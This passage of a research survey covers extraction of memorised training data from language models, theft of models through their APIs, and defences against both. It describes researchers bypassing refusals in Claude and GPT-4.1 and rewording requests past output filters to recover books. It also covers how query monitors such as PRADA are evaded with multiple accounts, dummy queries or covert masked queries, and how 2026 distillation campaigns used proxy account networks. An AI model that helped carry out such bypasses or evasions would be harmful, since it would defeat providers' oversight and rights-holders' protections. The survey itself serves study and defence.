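Someone with the weights can avoid these attempts by running the prefix and the continuation through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. When Hayes and colleagues compared this calculation with 1,000 actual samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, the results matched. An API that returned logprobs for text supplied by the customer would allow the same calculation, but OpenAI stopped offering this in 2023.

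A black-box attacker has to estimate *p* by sampling, and it takes about 100,000 attempts to estimate a *p* of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value. *The Great Gatsby* contains about 27,000 overlapping passages if a new one starts every ten characters, so measuring them all this way would take 2.7 billion answers of 50 tokens. At the $2 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for one GPT-3.5 model in 2023, that would cost $270,000.

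The gap is similar for passages that come out with small changes. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), estimating this risk reliably by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage, whereas a search that uses the model's probabilities gives a useful lower limit on the risk with about as much compute as 20 attempts. Counting near-verbatim copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B, another open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

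Calculating *p* requires having the passage already, so it measures the risk of extraction without revealing any new text. An attacker who doesn't know the text has to generate it and then distinguish it from text the model made up. Recognising it is easier when the attacker can check it elsewhere, as with a credit card number.

### Books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculated *p* throughout 200 books for 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked half at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta. They took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters and counted it as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%. More than 3,000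 runs took 394 days of processor time, or about three hours for each book and model.

The table shows how much of two books lies in continuations above three higher thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | Book | *p* ≥ 1% | *p* ≥ 10% | *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | First *Harry Potter* book | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
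| Llama 1 65B | First *Harry Potter* book | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | First *Harry Potter* book | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most books, including *Sandman Slim*. It had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, but almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. An average over a whole collection is therefore a poor guide to how much of any one book a model has memorised.

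The share of text memorised varied as much by model as by book. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The share also depended on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's share rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones.

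Tests for false alarms show that the 0.1% threshold is cautious. Cooper and colleagues tested novels published after the Llama models were trained. In one of them, no passage had a *p* above 10⁻¹⁵ apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and found only widely repeated text such as Bible verses.

The tester supplies half of every passage in these measurements, so a reader couldn't use them to obtain a book. But Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it keep writing from its own output. It produced almost the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped.

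The *Harry Potter* extraction used beam search, which tracks several possible continuations at once and returns the most probable. Beam search needs the model's probabilities at every step, so users of commercial APIs usually can't run it. Cooper and colleagues also stress that *Harry Potter* is an extreme case and that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

### Text from ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues tested how much memorised text an attacker can extract without already having that text. They prompted each open model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the output for runs of at least 50 tokens that matched the training data. When the training data was secret, they compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text instead. Of 494 ChatGPT outputs they checked by hand, 150 were somewhere on the internet but only 70 were in that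 collection.

| Model | Access | Share of output that was memorised | Different 50-token runs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | Weights | 1.438% | 2.9 million |
| LLaMA 65B | Weights | 0.789% | 2.9 million |
| Mistral 7B | Weights | 0.515% | 1.3 million |
| Falcon 7B | Weights | 0.069% | 100,000 |
| OPT 1.3B | Weights | 0.031% | 39,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | API | 0.852% | Not comparable (fewer queries) |
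| gpt-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | API | 0.02% | Not comparable (fewer queries) |

ChatGPT produced memorised text about 150 times as often once Nasr and colleagues found a way to push it out of its conversational behaviour. Until then, it had appeared to be the most private of these models. With $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They estimated that an attacker who spent more might extract about a gigabyte of text, but this assumes that ChatGPT behaves like a much smaller open model.

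The researchers found the weakness in July 2023 and told OpenAI on 30 August. They waited 90 days before publishing, and OpenAI worked with them to mitigate the problem. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. Blocking one kind of prompt makes memorised text harder to extract but does not remove it from the weights.

### Books from production models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the book's text. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table shows the best run for the first *Harry Potter* book.

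| Model | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Longest block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok complied with the opening request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until Ahmed and colleagues bypassed their safeguards, which almost always took many more attempts with GPT-4.1 than with Claude. The researchers also adjusted their later requests to avoid output filters.

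Most of the other runs recovered 10% of the book or less, but Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, including *1984* and two that are out of copyright. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced was about 3,700 words. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training.

The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report the best single run. They notified the four companies in September 2025 and found in December that the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The tests do not cover the newer models that providers have since released.

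### What reduced extraction through the API?

An API did not prevent the extraction of a nearly complete book. The shares of *Harry Potter* extracted from Llama's weights and through Claude's API differ by only a few percentage points, although the two tests counted matches differently. The low figures for other books are harder to interpret, because a model may have refused or may never have memorised the book, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

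Training a model to behave as an assistant has a large effect on how much memorised text it outputs. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted two models with the real text that came before the last 50 tokens. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closely related model that is not conversational, completed 75%. Both models were available only through OpenAI's API, so black-box access can't explain the difference. Part of the reason is that a chat model is trained to answer a message instead of continuing a text.

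The effect also appears in a model with public weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions, measuring the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in runs of five or more. This share reached 92% before the training and was 10.5–24.5% after it. If Meta had published only the instruction-trained weights, simple tests would have missed much of the memorised text, though anyone with the weights could have trained the model further to recover it.

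Refusals account for much of GPT-4.1's low figure. It stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but it sometimes accepted a request it had earlier refused. Ahmed and colleagues extracted more by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals, although this also meant giving the model more of the book's text.

The price of queries was a small obstacle to extracting a single book, but it matters more for extraction in bulk. Nasr and colleagues generated about 500 billion tokens with GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, and found over 30 million different memorised runs of text. They still extracted only about 35% of the passages that the model was known to complete when given the real prefix. Generating 500 billion tokens with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost $1 million at 2023 prices.

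Other differences come from how developers built the models. Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B are the same size and both have public weights, but Mistral produced 13 times as many different runs of memorised text, perhaps partly because its training data more closely resembled the researchers' web collection. Larger models usually memorise more, and newer Llama models memorised more than older ones of similar size. Models also tend to reproduce more of popular books. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between how much of a book models reproduced and its number of ratings on the book-review site Goodreads.

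Isolating the effect of access would require testing one model on the same books twice, once with the weights and once through its commercial API. For a closed model, only the provider or a tester it trusts could do this.

### Removing duplicates, filtering output and limiting attempts

Text that appears many times in the training data is more likely to be memorised, so developers remove duplicates before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained without the duplicates produced memorised text a tenth as often. This protection remains when someone downloads the weights and runs them without the developer's output filter.

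Deduplication works less well for the most repeated text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that, among sequences repeated fewer than 35 times in the original data, deduplication reduced the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help for sequences repeated more than about 100 times, probably because no practical method finds every near-copy. Deduplication is likely to miss copies of passages from a famous novel quoted all over the web for the same reason.

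Deduplicating the training data helped the Pythia models even less. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found only a slight reduction in memorisation, and suggests that training on the smaller dataset for one and a half passes may have offset the benefit. In Nasr and colleagues' test, the deduplicated 6.9-billion-weight Pythia produced slightly more distinct memorised runs of text than the ordinary one, 1.31 million compared with 1.28 million. Differential privacy gives a formal guarantee, but that guarantee also weakens each time a text is repeated in the training data.

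An output filter compares an answer with a store of protected text before the customer sees it. Google's filter for Gemini returns an empty response when it detects protected text, and Liu and colleagues triggered it with *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and other popular novels. A filter can only recognise text the provider has stored, so it works better for published books than for a private email the provider doesn't know is in the training data. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

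Small changes can also get memorised text past a filter. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text. The model still produced slightly altered versions of memorised passages, sometimes in response to unmodified prompts. A filter that also blocked near matches would catch more of these, but it would presumably block more legitimate quotations and stock phrases too.

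Providers can also limit how many times a customer samples an answer, though this does little for the text most at risk of extraction. Hayes and colleagues suggest choosing the largest number of attempts an attacker could make and checking that sensitive passages would take more than that to extract. With a limit of five attempts per prompt, a weakly memorised passage with *p* = 0.001 has only a 0.5% chance of appearing. A passage with *p* = 0.5 has a 97% chance, and 43% of *Harry Potter* had a *p* at least that high in Llama 3.1 70B.

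It also does less against an attacker who doesn't care which passage they extract. If 10,000 passages each have a *p* of 0.001, trying each prefix just once should produce about ten of them.

### Fine-tuning through an API

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer queries that version through the API. This level of access falls between open weights and query-only access, because customers can change the weights without seeing them. Those changes can undo some of the model's refusal training.

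Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their providers' APIs, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 through a training service. They trained the models on an ordinary creative-writing task using Haruki Murakami's novels. They then tested the models on books by 32 other authors, using prompts that described what happens in a passage but left out its text. They generated 100 answers to each prompt and removed any matches that came from the prompt's own wording.

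Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.36% of a book's words in runs of five or more, and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on Murakami's work, the average across the three models was 48.54%, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words.

The average overstates how much readable text came out. Runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the matched text, and runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6%, which is less than 3% of a typical book. The researchers also combined matches from all 100 answers, which they could do only because they had the book for comparison. Long runs still covered a substantial part of some books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

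The fine-tuning examples contained none of the books tested, so the memorised text must have come from the original training. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on *The Handmaid's Tale* with different fine-tuning examples. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's, while machine-written stories produced almost no long runs of memorised text. Screening customers' uploads for copyrighted text would therefore not stop this kind of extraction.

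Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on Murakami also raised the share of a book it reproduced, from 10.5–24.5% to 49.7–80.3%, recovering most of what instruction training had suppressed. The three main models tended to reproduce the same words from the same books, and their scores for each book had correlations of at least 0.90. Two of these models were closed and one had public weights, so shared training data probably explains the amount memorised better than the type of access does.

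Google's output filter still checked Gemini's answers after fine-tuning and lowered some of the model's scores. A provider that offers fine-tuning can keep such a filter in place.

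## What do query limits and monitoring achieve in research tests?

A query limit slows an attack down but doesn't make any single answer less informative. If an attack needs *Q* queries, the provider allows *L* queries per account per day, and the attacker has *A* accounts, the attack takes

*Q* / (*L* × *A*) days.

Reconstructing all 1,000 people in a face-recognition model from its scores takes about 40 million queries. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 40,000 days, or about 110 years, but 24,000 accounts sharing the work would need less than two days.

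The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on what data they already have. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares attacks on a classifier of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. An attacker with unlabelled photographs of the right kind needs fewer than 10,000 queries, while one who has no photographs and must generate artificial images needs 20 million.

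| Attack | Queries | Time with one account | Accounts needed to finish in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying Amazon's digit classifier | 650 | Under a day | 1 |
| Distillation from 10,000 answers | 10,000 | 10 days | 2 |
| Reconstructing one face from scores | 40,000 | 40 days | 6 |
| Copying a ReLU network with 100,000 weights | 3 million | 8 years | 429 |
| Copying the CIFAR-10 classifier with artificial images | 20 million | 55 years | 2,858 |
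| Reconstructing 1,000 faces from scores | 40 million | 110 years | 5,715 |

A limit of 1,000 queries per account per day hardly affects distillation, and a much lower one would drive away honest customers who have thousands of photographs to label. The limit works against attacks that need millions of queries only if accounts are hard to get. If each extra account costs $10, an attacker would spend $57,150 on accounts to reconstruct 1,000 faces in a week, but only $20 for distillation.

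### How much a fixed number of answers can reveal

An answer that can take 2ᵇ different values carries at most *b* bits of information, so *Q* answers carry at most *Q* × *b* bits. This limit applies to every possible attack.

The image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues attacked has 193 million weights, or about 6.2 billion bits if each weight takes 32 bits. A label from 1,000 classes carries just under 10 bits, so determining every bit of the weights would take at least 620 million queries, or 1,700 years at 1,000 queries a day. If the API returned all 1,000 scores at 32 bits each, the minimum would fall to 193,000 queries, or about six months at the same rate.

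The limit constrains imitation much less than it constrains copying the weights. A language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each carry at most 830 million bits, less than 1% of that. Yet Zhang and colleagues raised a student model's score on hard science problems by about half with only 10,000 reasoning traces.

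The difference comes from what the attacker already knows. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who knows that a model is one of 1,000 possibilities, an uncertainty of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Answers that narrow the list to 20 models remove 5.64 of those bits. An attacker who could narrow the list to 20 before sending any queries would need queries only for the remaining 4.3 bits. A student model that has already learned grammar, facts and arithmetic has a similar head start. It can also be useful without matching the target exactly.

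Learning theory gives a related formula for how many answers are too many. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while the owner keeps control of their use, proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure if the attacker can make unlimited queries. To stop an attacker from making a copy with error ε, the owner must keep the number of answers *N* below

*c*(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where *d* measures the complexity of the model, δ is the allowed probability of failure and *c* is a constant. Halving ε quadruples the number of answers, so a provider that only wants to prevent very accurate copies can be more generous. Staying below the limit is necessary but may not be sufficient. The formula assumes randomly chosen examples, and an attacker who chooses queries well or starts from a capable model could need far fewer.

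### Spotting an attack from its queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) tried to detect attackers from how each customer's queries relate to one another. Many attackers at the time had only a few real images and made more by adding fixed-size changes to those they had already sent. PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier image from the same customer that got the same label. These distances should roughly follow a bell curve for an honest customer, whereas many of an attacker's cluster around the size of the artificial change.

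After 100 queries, PRADA calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for bell-shaped data, and raises an alarm if the statistic is below a threshold. Juuti and colleagues tested four attacks on a digit classifier and a German traffic sign classifier. The table shows how many queries each attacker had made when the alarm sounded.

| Attack | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Signs, threshold 0.87 | Signs, threshold 0.94 |
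|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues' attack | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Artificial images with large changes | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Artificial images with altered colours | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| Tramèr and colleagues' attack on neural networks | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| False alarms | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real or random images to artificial ones. The 0.1% figure excludes a test that imitated a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached. These photographs are also close together, and they caused many false alarms at a threshold of 0.94. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

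An attacker can try to hide the pattern among dummy queries. Juuti and colleagues calculated that Papernot and colleagues' attack on the digit classifier would need 14,274 dummies to hide its 1,600 useful queries. Across all the attacks, hiding the pattern would take 3 to 10 dummies for each useful query. These figures are minimums because the researchers only chose suitable distances for the dummies and found it hard to produce images that matched them.

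Using several accounts is a much easier way to evade PRADA. It examines each customer separately, and only after that customer has sent more than 100 queries, so an attacker could send 100 queries from each of 16 accounts, 1,600 in total, without PRADA examining any of them.

PRADA also misses attacks that use only real photographs, such as Knockoff Nets, because the queries contain no artificial changes to cause a cluster. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated this attack and found that PRADA did not distinguish the attack's queries from honest ones.

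In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the detector compares a customer's queries with the model's training data instead. It stores the target network's internal representation of the customer's most recent images. For each class, it then calculates how far their mean and spread are from those of the training images:

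|*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ₐ|² + tr(*Σ*ᵣ + *Σ*ₐ − 2(*Σ*ᵣ*Σ*ₐ)^½)

where *μ*ᵣ and *Σ*ᵣ are the mean and covariance for the training images and *μ*ₐ and *Σ*ₐ are those for the account. The covariance records how much the numbers vary and which ones vary together, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting table. The detector averages the result over the classes, giving more weight to those that the customer's images fall into most often. If the average is too high, the customer gets random labels.

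Mei and colleagues compared their detector with PRADA after setting both to catch 95% of malicious queries. The last two columns show how often each detector wrongly flagged benign queries.

| Target trained on | Honest queries | Attack queries | PRADA | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Other CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 photographs | 95.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Other CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-10 photographs | 70.2% | 11.1% |
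| CIFAR-10 photographs | Similar images from another dataset | CIFAR-100 photographs | 49.2% | 1.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits from another dataset | Pictures of clothing | 100% | 8.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Only three of those digits | Pictures of clothing | 25.1% | 14.5% |

The new detector did better than PRADA in every test, but the attacks all used real images, and PRADA was not designed to catch such attacks. The new detector raised more false alarms when honest customers' digits came from a different source or covered only some of the classes, as real customers' images may well do.

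The detector relies on legitimate users' queries resembling the training data more than an attacker's do. Attackers with plenty of suitable images may still have a reason to steal the model if they lack labels, although Mei and colleagues argue that having the images removes any reason to. A company with a million unlabelled medical scans, for instance, could save a great deal by getting labels from a rival's model.

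An attacker with only a few suitable images can spread them among unsuitable ones. For example, if a detector checks the last 256 images and accepts any batch in which at least 10% are suitable, an attacker with 1,000 suitable images can get 10,000 queries past it by sending nine unsuitable images after each suitable one. If the detector checks only the last four images, at most 4,000 queries get through, but four images give a much less reliable estimate of the mean and spread.

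### Giving misleading answers

A provider that suspects an attack can keep answering but alter the answers so that they make bad training data. In 2020, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, who had designed Knockoff Nets, proposed changing the probabilities to push the surrogate's training in the wrong direction. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that calculating the gradients for this takes a lot of computation.

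Such a defence often keeps the most likely label unchanged to protect honest customers. If the true probabilities are 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% fox, the provider might return 51% cat, 4% dog and 45% fox. But an attacker can ignore the altered probabilities, keep only the label "cat" and lose little accuracy. Juuti and colleagues found that training on labels instead of probabilities had almost no effect on how often the surrogate agreed with the target, although adversarial inputs made on the surrogate transferred less well. Mei and colleagues cite a label-only attack whose copies reached about 93% of the target's performance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

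The provider therefore has to return some wrong labels, which also harms honest customers. Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, also from 2020, gives wrong answers only to queries that look unlike the training data. According to Dziedzic and colleagues, it assumes that the provider knows what kind of unusual data attackers will send, which is hard to define in advance.

Returning wrong labels at random does little to stop an attacker, who can repeat each question and take the most common answer. If 20% of answers to a yes-or-no question are wrong, the most common answer is wrong only 1.2% of the time after 11 repetitions and 0.1% after 21. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that an attacker can overcome random errors in a yes-or-no classifier with only a logarithmic increase in queries. The provider can prevent this by giving the same wrong answer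 every time, but then honest customers can't correct errors by repeating a question either.

*QUEEN* (2024) chooses the wrong answer deliberately. Suppose the surrogate gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and the true answer is 0.7. Training on the true answer would raise the surrogate's probability by an amount proportional to the difference of 0.2. *QUEEN* instead returns

2 × 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.3,

which pushes the surrogate the same distance in the opposite direction. The provider can't see the surrogate, so it has to estimate the 0.5. If "dog" is the only other class, the altered answer also changes the label from cat to dog. To limit the harm, *QUEEN* answers some queries honestly even among those it considers sensitive, and controls how many of these honest answers it gives. It also proves a limit on how accurately an attacker can recover the original probabilities.

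### Making customers work for each answer

Dziedzic and colleagues leave the answers unchanged but require the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before receiving each batch. The server sends a string of characters, and the computer tries different endings until the string's hash, a random-looking number, starts with *k* zeros in binary. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the search takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, and each extra zero doubles that number. The server can check the solution with one calculation.

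The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the customer seems to be learning. The provider trains up to 250 smaller models on its training data and has them vote on each query. Disagreement suggests that the answer would reveal more about the training data than the answer to an ordinary query would. The provider adds up the estimated amount revealed to each customer and compares it with the total expected from an honest customer after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

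The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the classifier's answers, including a copy trained on the answers to the honest customer.

| Customer | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with suitable photographs | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
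| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

Honest customers waited 23% longer. The wait grew by 14% on handwritten digits and 3% on house numbers, well within the researchers' target of at most doubling the original time. However, these customers sent randomly chosen images much like the training data. A customer with unusual photographs would probably face the same puzzles as an attacker.

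The attacker with suitable photographs made the best copy and waited only 31 seconds longer. Its images were the same kind as an honest customer's, so the puzzles could not distinguish the two. The attack also used 8,000 unlabelled photographs that it never had to send to the provider.

Even the attacker with unrelated photographs could make a copy after a day. Customers with faster computers solve the puzzles sooner, and an attacker can divide the puzzles among many computers. An attacker can also use several accounts, so that the running total that sets puzzle difficulty stays smaller for each one. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately to remove the advantage of using several accounts, but they did not test this.

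### Queries that a monitor cannot recognise

Better monitoring may not stop extraction, because some extraction queries are provably hard to tell from random ones. In *Covert Learning* (2021), Canetti and Karchmer designed attacks in which an observer who sees every query and answer learns no more about the model than they could from random examples.

The simplest of their attacks copies a parity function, which adds up a secret selection of the input's bits and returns 1 if the total is odd. Suppose the function uses the first and fourth of four bits. The attacker wants to query 1000 to find out whether the first bit matters, but that query would reveal the attacker's purpose. The attacker first queries several random inputs, including 1010 and 0111, and gets the answer 1 for both. Adding these two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives the mask 1101. Adding the mask to 1000 gives 0101,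 which the attacker sends instead of 1000.

The answer to 0101 is 1. The attacker knows that the answer for the mask is 1 + 1 = 0, so the answer to the original question is 1, which means the first bit matters. Anyone monitoring the queries sees only inputs that look random and doesn't know which ones the attacker combined.

With four bits, the monitor could try every combination, so the attack uses much longer inputs and flips a few bits of each mask at random. Finding the combination then means solving learning parity with noise, a problem with no known efficient solution. Canetti and Karchmer assume that none exists. Under a stronger version of that assumption, they also show how to covertly learn an approximate copy of a decision tree. In that attack, the noise makes some answers unusable, but the attacker can still recover the tree by combining many answers.

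Under the assumption, the masked queries can't be efficiently distinguished from random ones, so an efficient monitor that allows customers to send random inputs can't reliably catch this attack. This holds for any efficient analysis of the queries, so a better statistical test would not help.

Misleading answers also have limits as a defence. Canetti and Karchmer describe an attacker who already has some correctly labelled examples and mixes disguised tests among the other queries. The provider can't tell the tests from the rest, so if it alters enough answers to spoil the copy, the attacker will probably notice. The provider can still prevent the copying, but it can't easily trick the attacker into accepting a bad copy.

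The proof does not cover neural networks or language models. The queries look like random strings of bits, not like photographs or questions from ordinary customers, so an image service could reject them. The attack is useful only when the model can't be learned efficiently from random examples, since otherwise anyone could copy it from those. It also doesn't get around a limit on the number of queries or hide who pays for the accounts.

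*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) divides the queries among several servers. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) notes that covert learning with several servers doesn't require assuming that certain problems are hard to solve. Several accounts might take the place of the servers if the provider never compared their records, though the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of servers.

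### Recognising a copy afterwards

The risk of being caught afterwards could deter a company that plans to sell a copy, but Dziedzic and colleagues point out that it would not deter an attacker who keeps the copy secret or uses it only to prepare other attacks.

For classifiers, the provider can train a secret pattern into its model or test the suspect model for signs of the provider's private training data. For language models, it can watermark the generated text by using a secret key and the preceding few tokens to influence the random choice of each token. The text looks normal to anyone without the key, but a model trained on it picks up traces of these choices.

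The established way to detect a copy is to count how often the suspect model writes tokens that the key favours. This works poorly if the favoured tokens depend on several preceding tokens, because the same preceding sequence rarely recurs in the suspect model's answers.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, instead look at how the suspect's answers would change another model. They calculate the average gradient that would make a small, fixed model more likely to write the suspect's answers. They do the same with answers from the original teacher, watermarked with the real key and then with many decoy keys. After removing what unwatermarked models have in common, they rank the keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's. If *M* is the number of decoys and *m* of them match at least as well as the real key, the probability of such a good ranking by chance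 is

(1 + *m*) / (*M* + 1).

Showing that this probability is at most 0.1% therefore takes at least 999 decoys, all of which must match less well than the real key. Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 students that had learned from a watermarked model's solutions to mathematics problems. The students had between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the two methods detected these shares of the copies:

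| Preceding tokens that influence the watermark | Counting favoured tokens | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 45% |

Detection still worked after the attacker stored the student's weights less precisely, removed some of them or trained the student further with reinforcement learning. Further training on unwatermarked text made detection less reliable because the student's answers showed the pattern less clearly. The pattern remained easy to find in the weights, but the suspected company would have to hand those over. A negative result also applies only to the subject tested, so a model that passes on mathematics might still have copied the teacher's answers on programming.

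According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. The tests assume that an attacker trains on the watermarked text without altering it. Traces rebuilt with Zhang and colleagues' method would presumably carry much less of the watermark.

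## What have access controls achieved against real copying campaigns?

In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that outsiders were using their language models to train competing ones. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have banned accounts, tightened sign-up checks and restricted access to reasoning traces. Anthropic claims that its latest measures cut the extraction of reasoning data by 90–99%. Nobody outside the company has verified that figure, and it doesn't measure how much less the rivals' models learned.

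### The campaigns reported in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Signs that identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
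| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it did not publish the underlying records. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to that model within 24 hours.

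Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The developers got around this by using proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fake (Sybil) accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them, within hours according to Just Security, a US law and policy journal.

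The campaigns stood out only when Anthropic looked at many accounts together. A prompt asking for a careful data analysis is harmless by itself, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. PRADA and other detectors that examine each customer separately would miss this pattern.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes similar accusations by OpenAI in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to copy American models and reported that Chinese companies were using unauthorised resellers to avoid its controls. In a threat report published the same day, Google said one campaign had sent over 100,000 prompts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. That is less than 1% of the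 number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax.

### Larger campaigns over the summer

In September, Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese developers, adding Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime to the original three. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the counts for four of them. Between May and July, Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges with Claude and Moonshot over 23 million. Zhipu had over 3.4 million in June and July, and DeepSeek over 12.1 million in 14 days of July.

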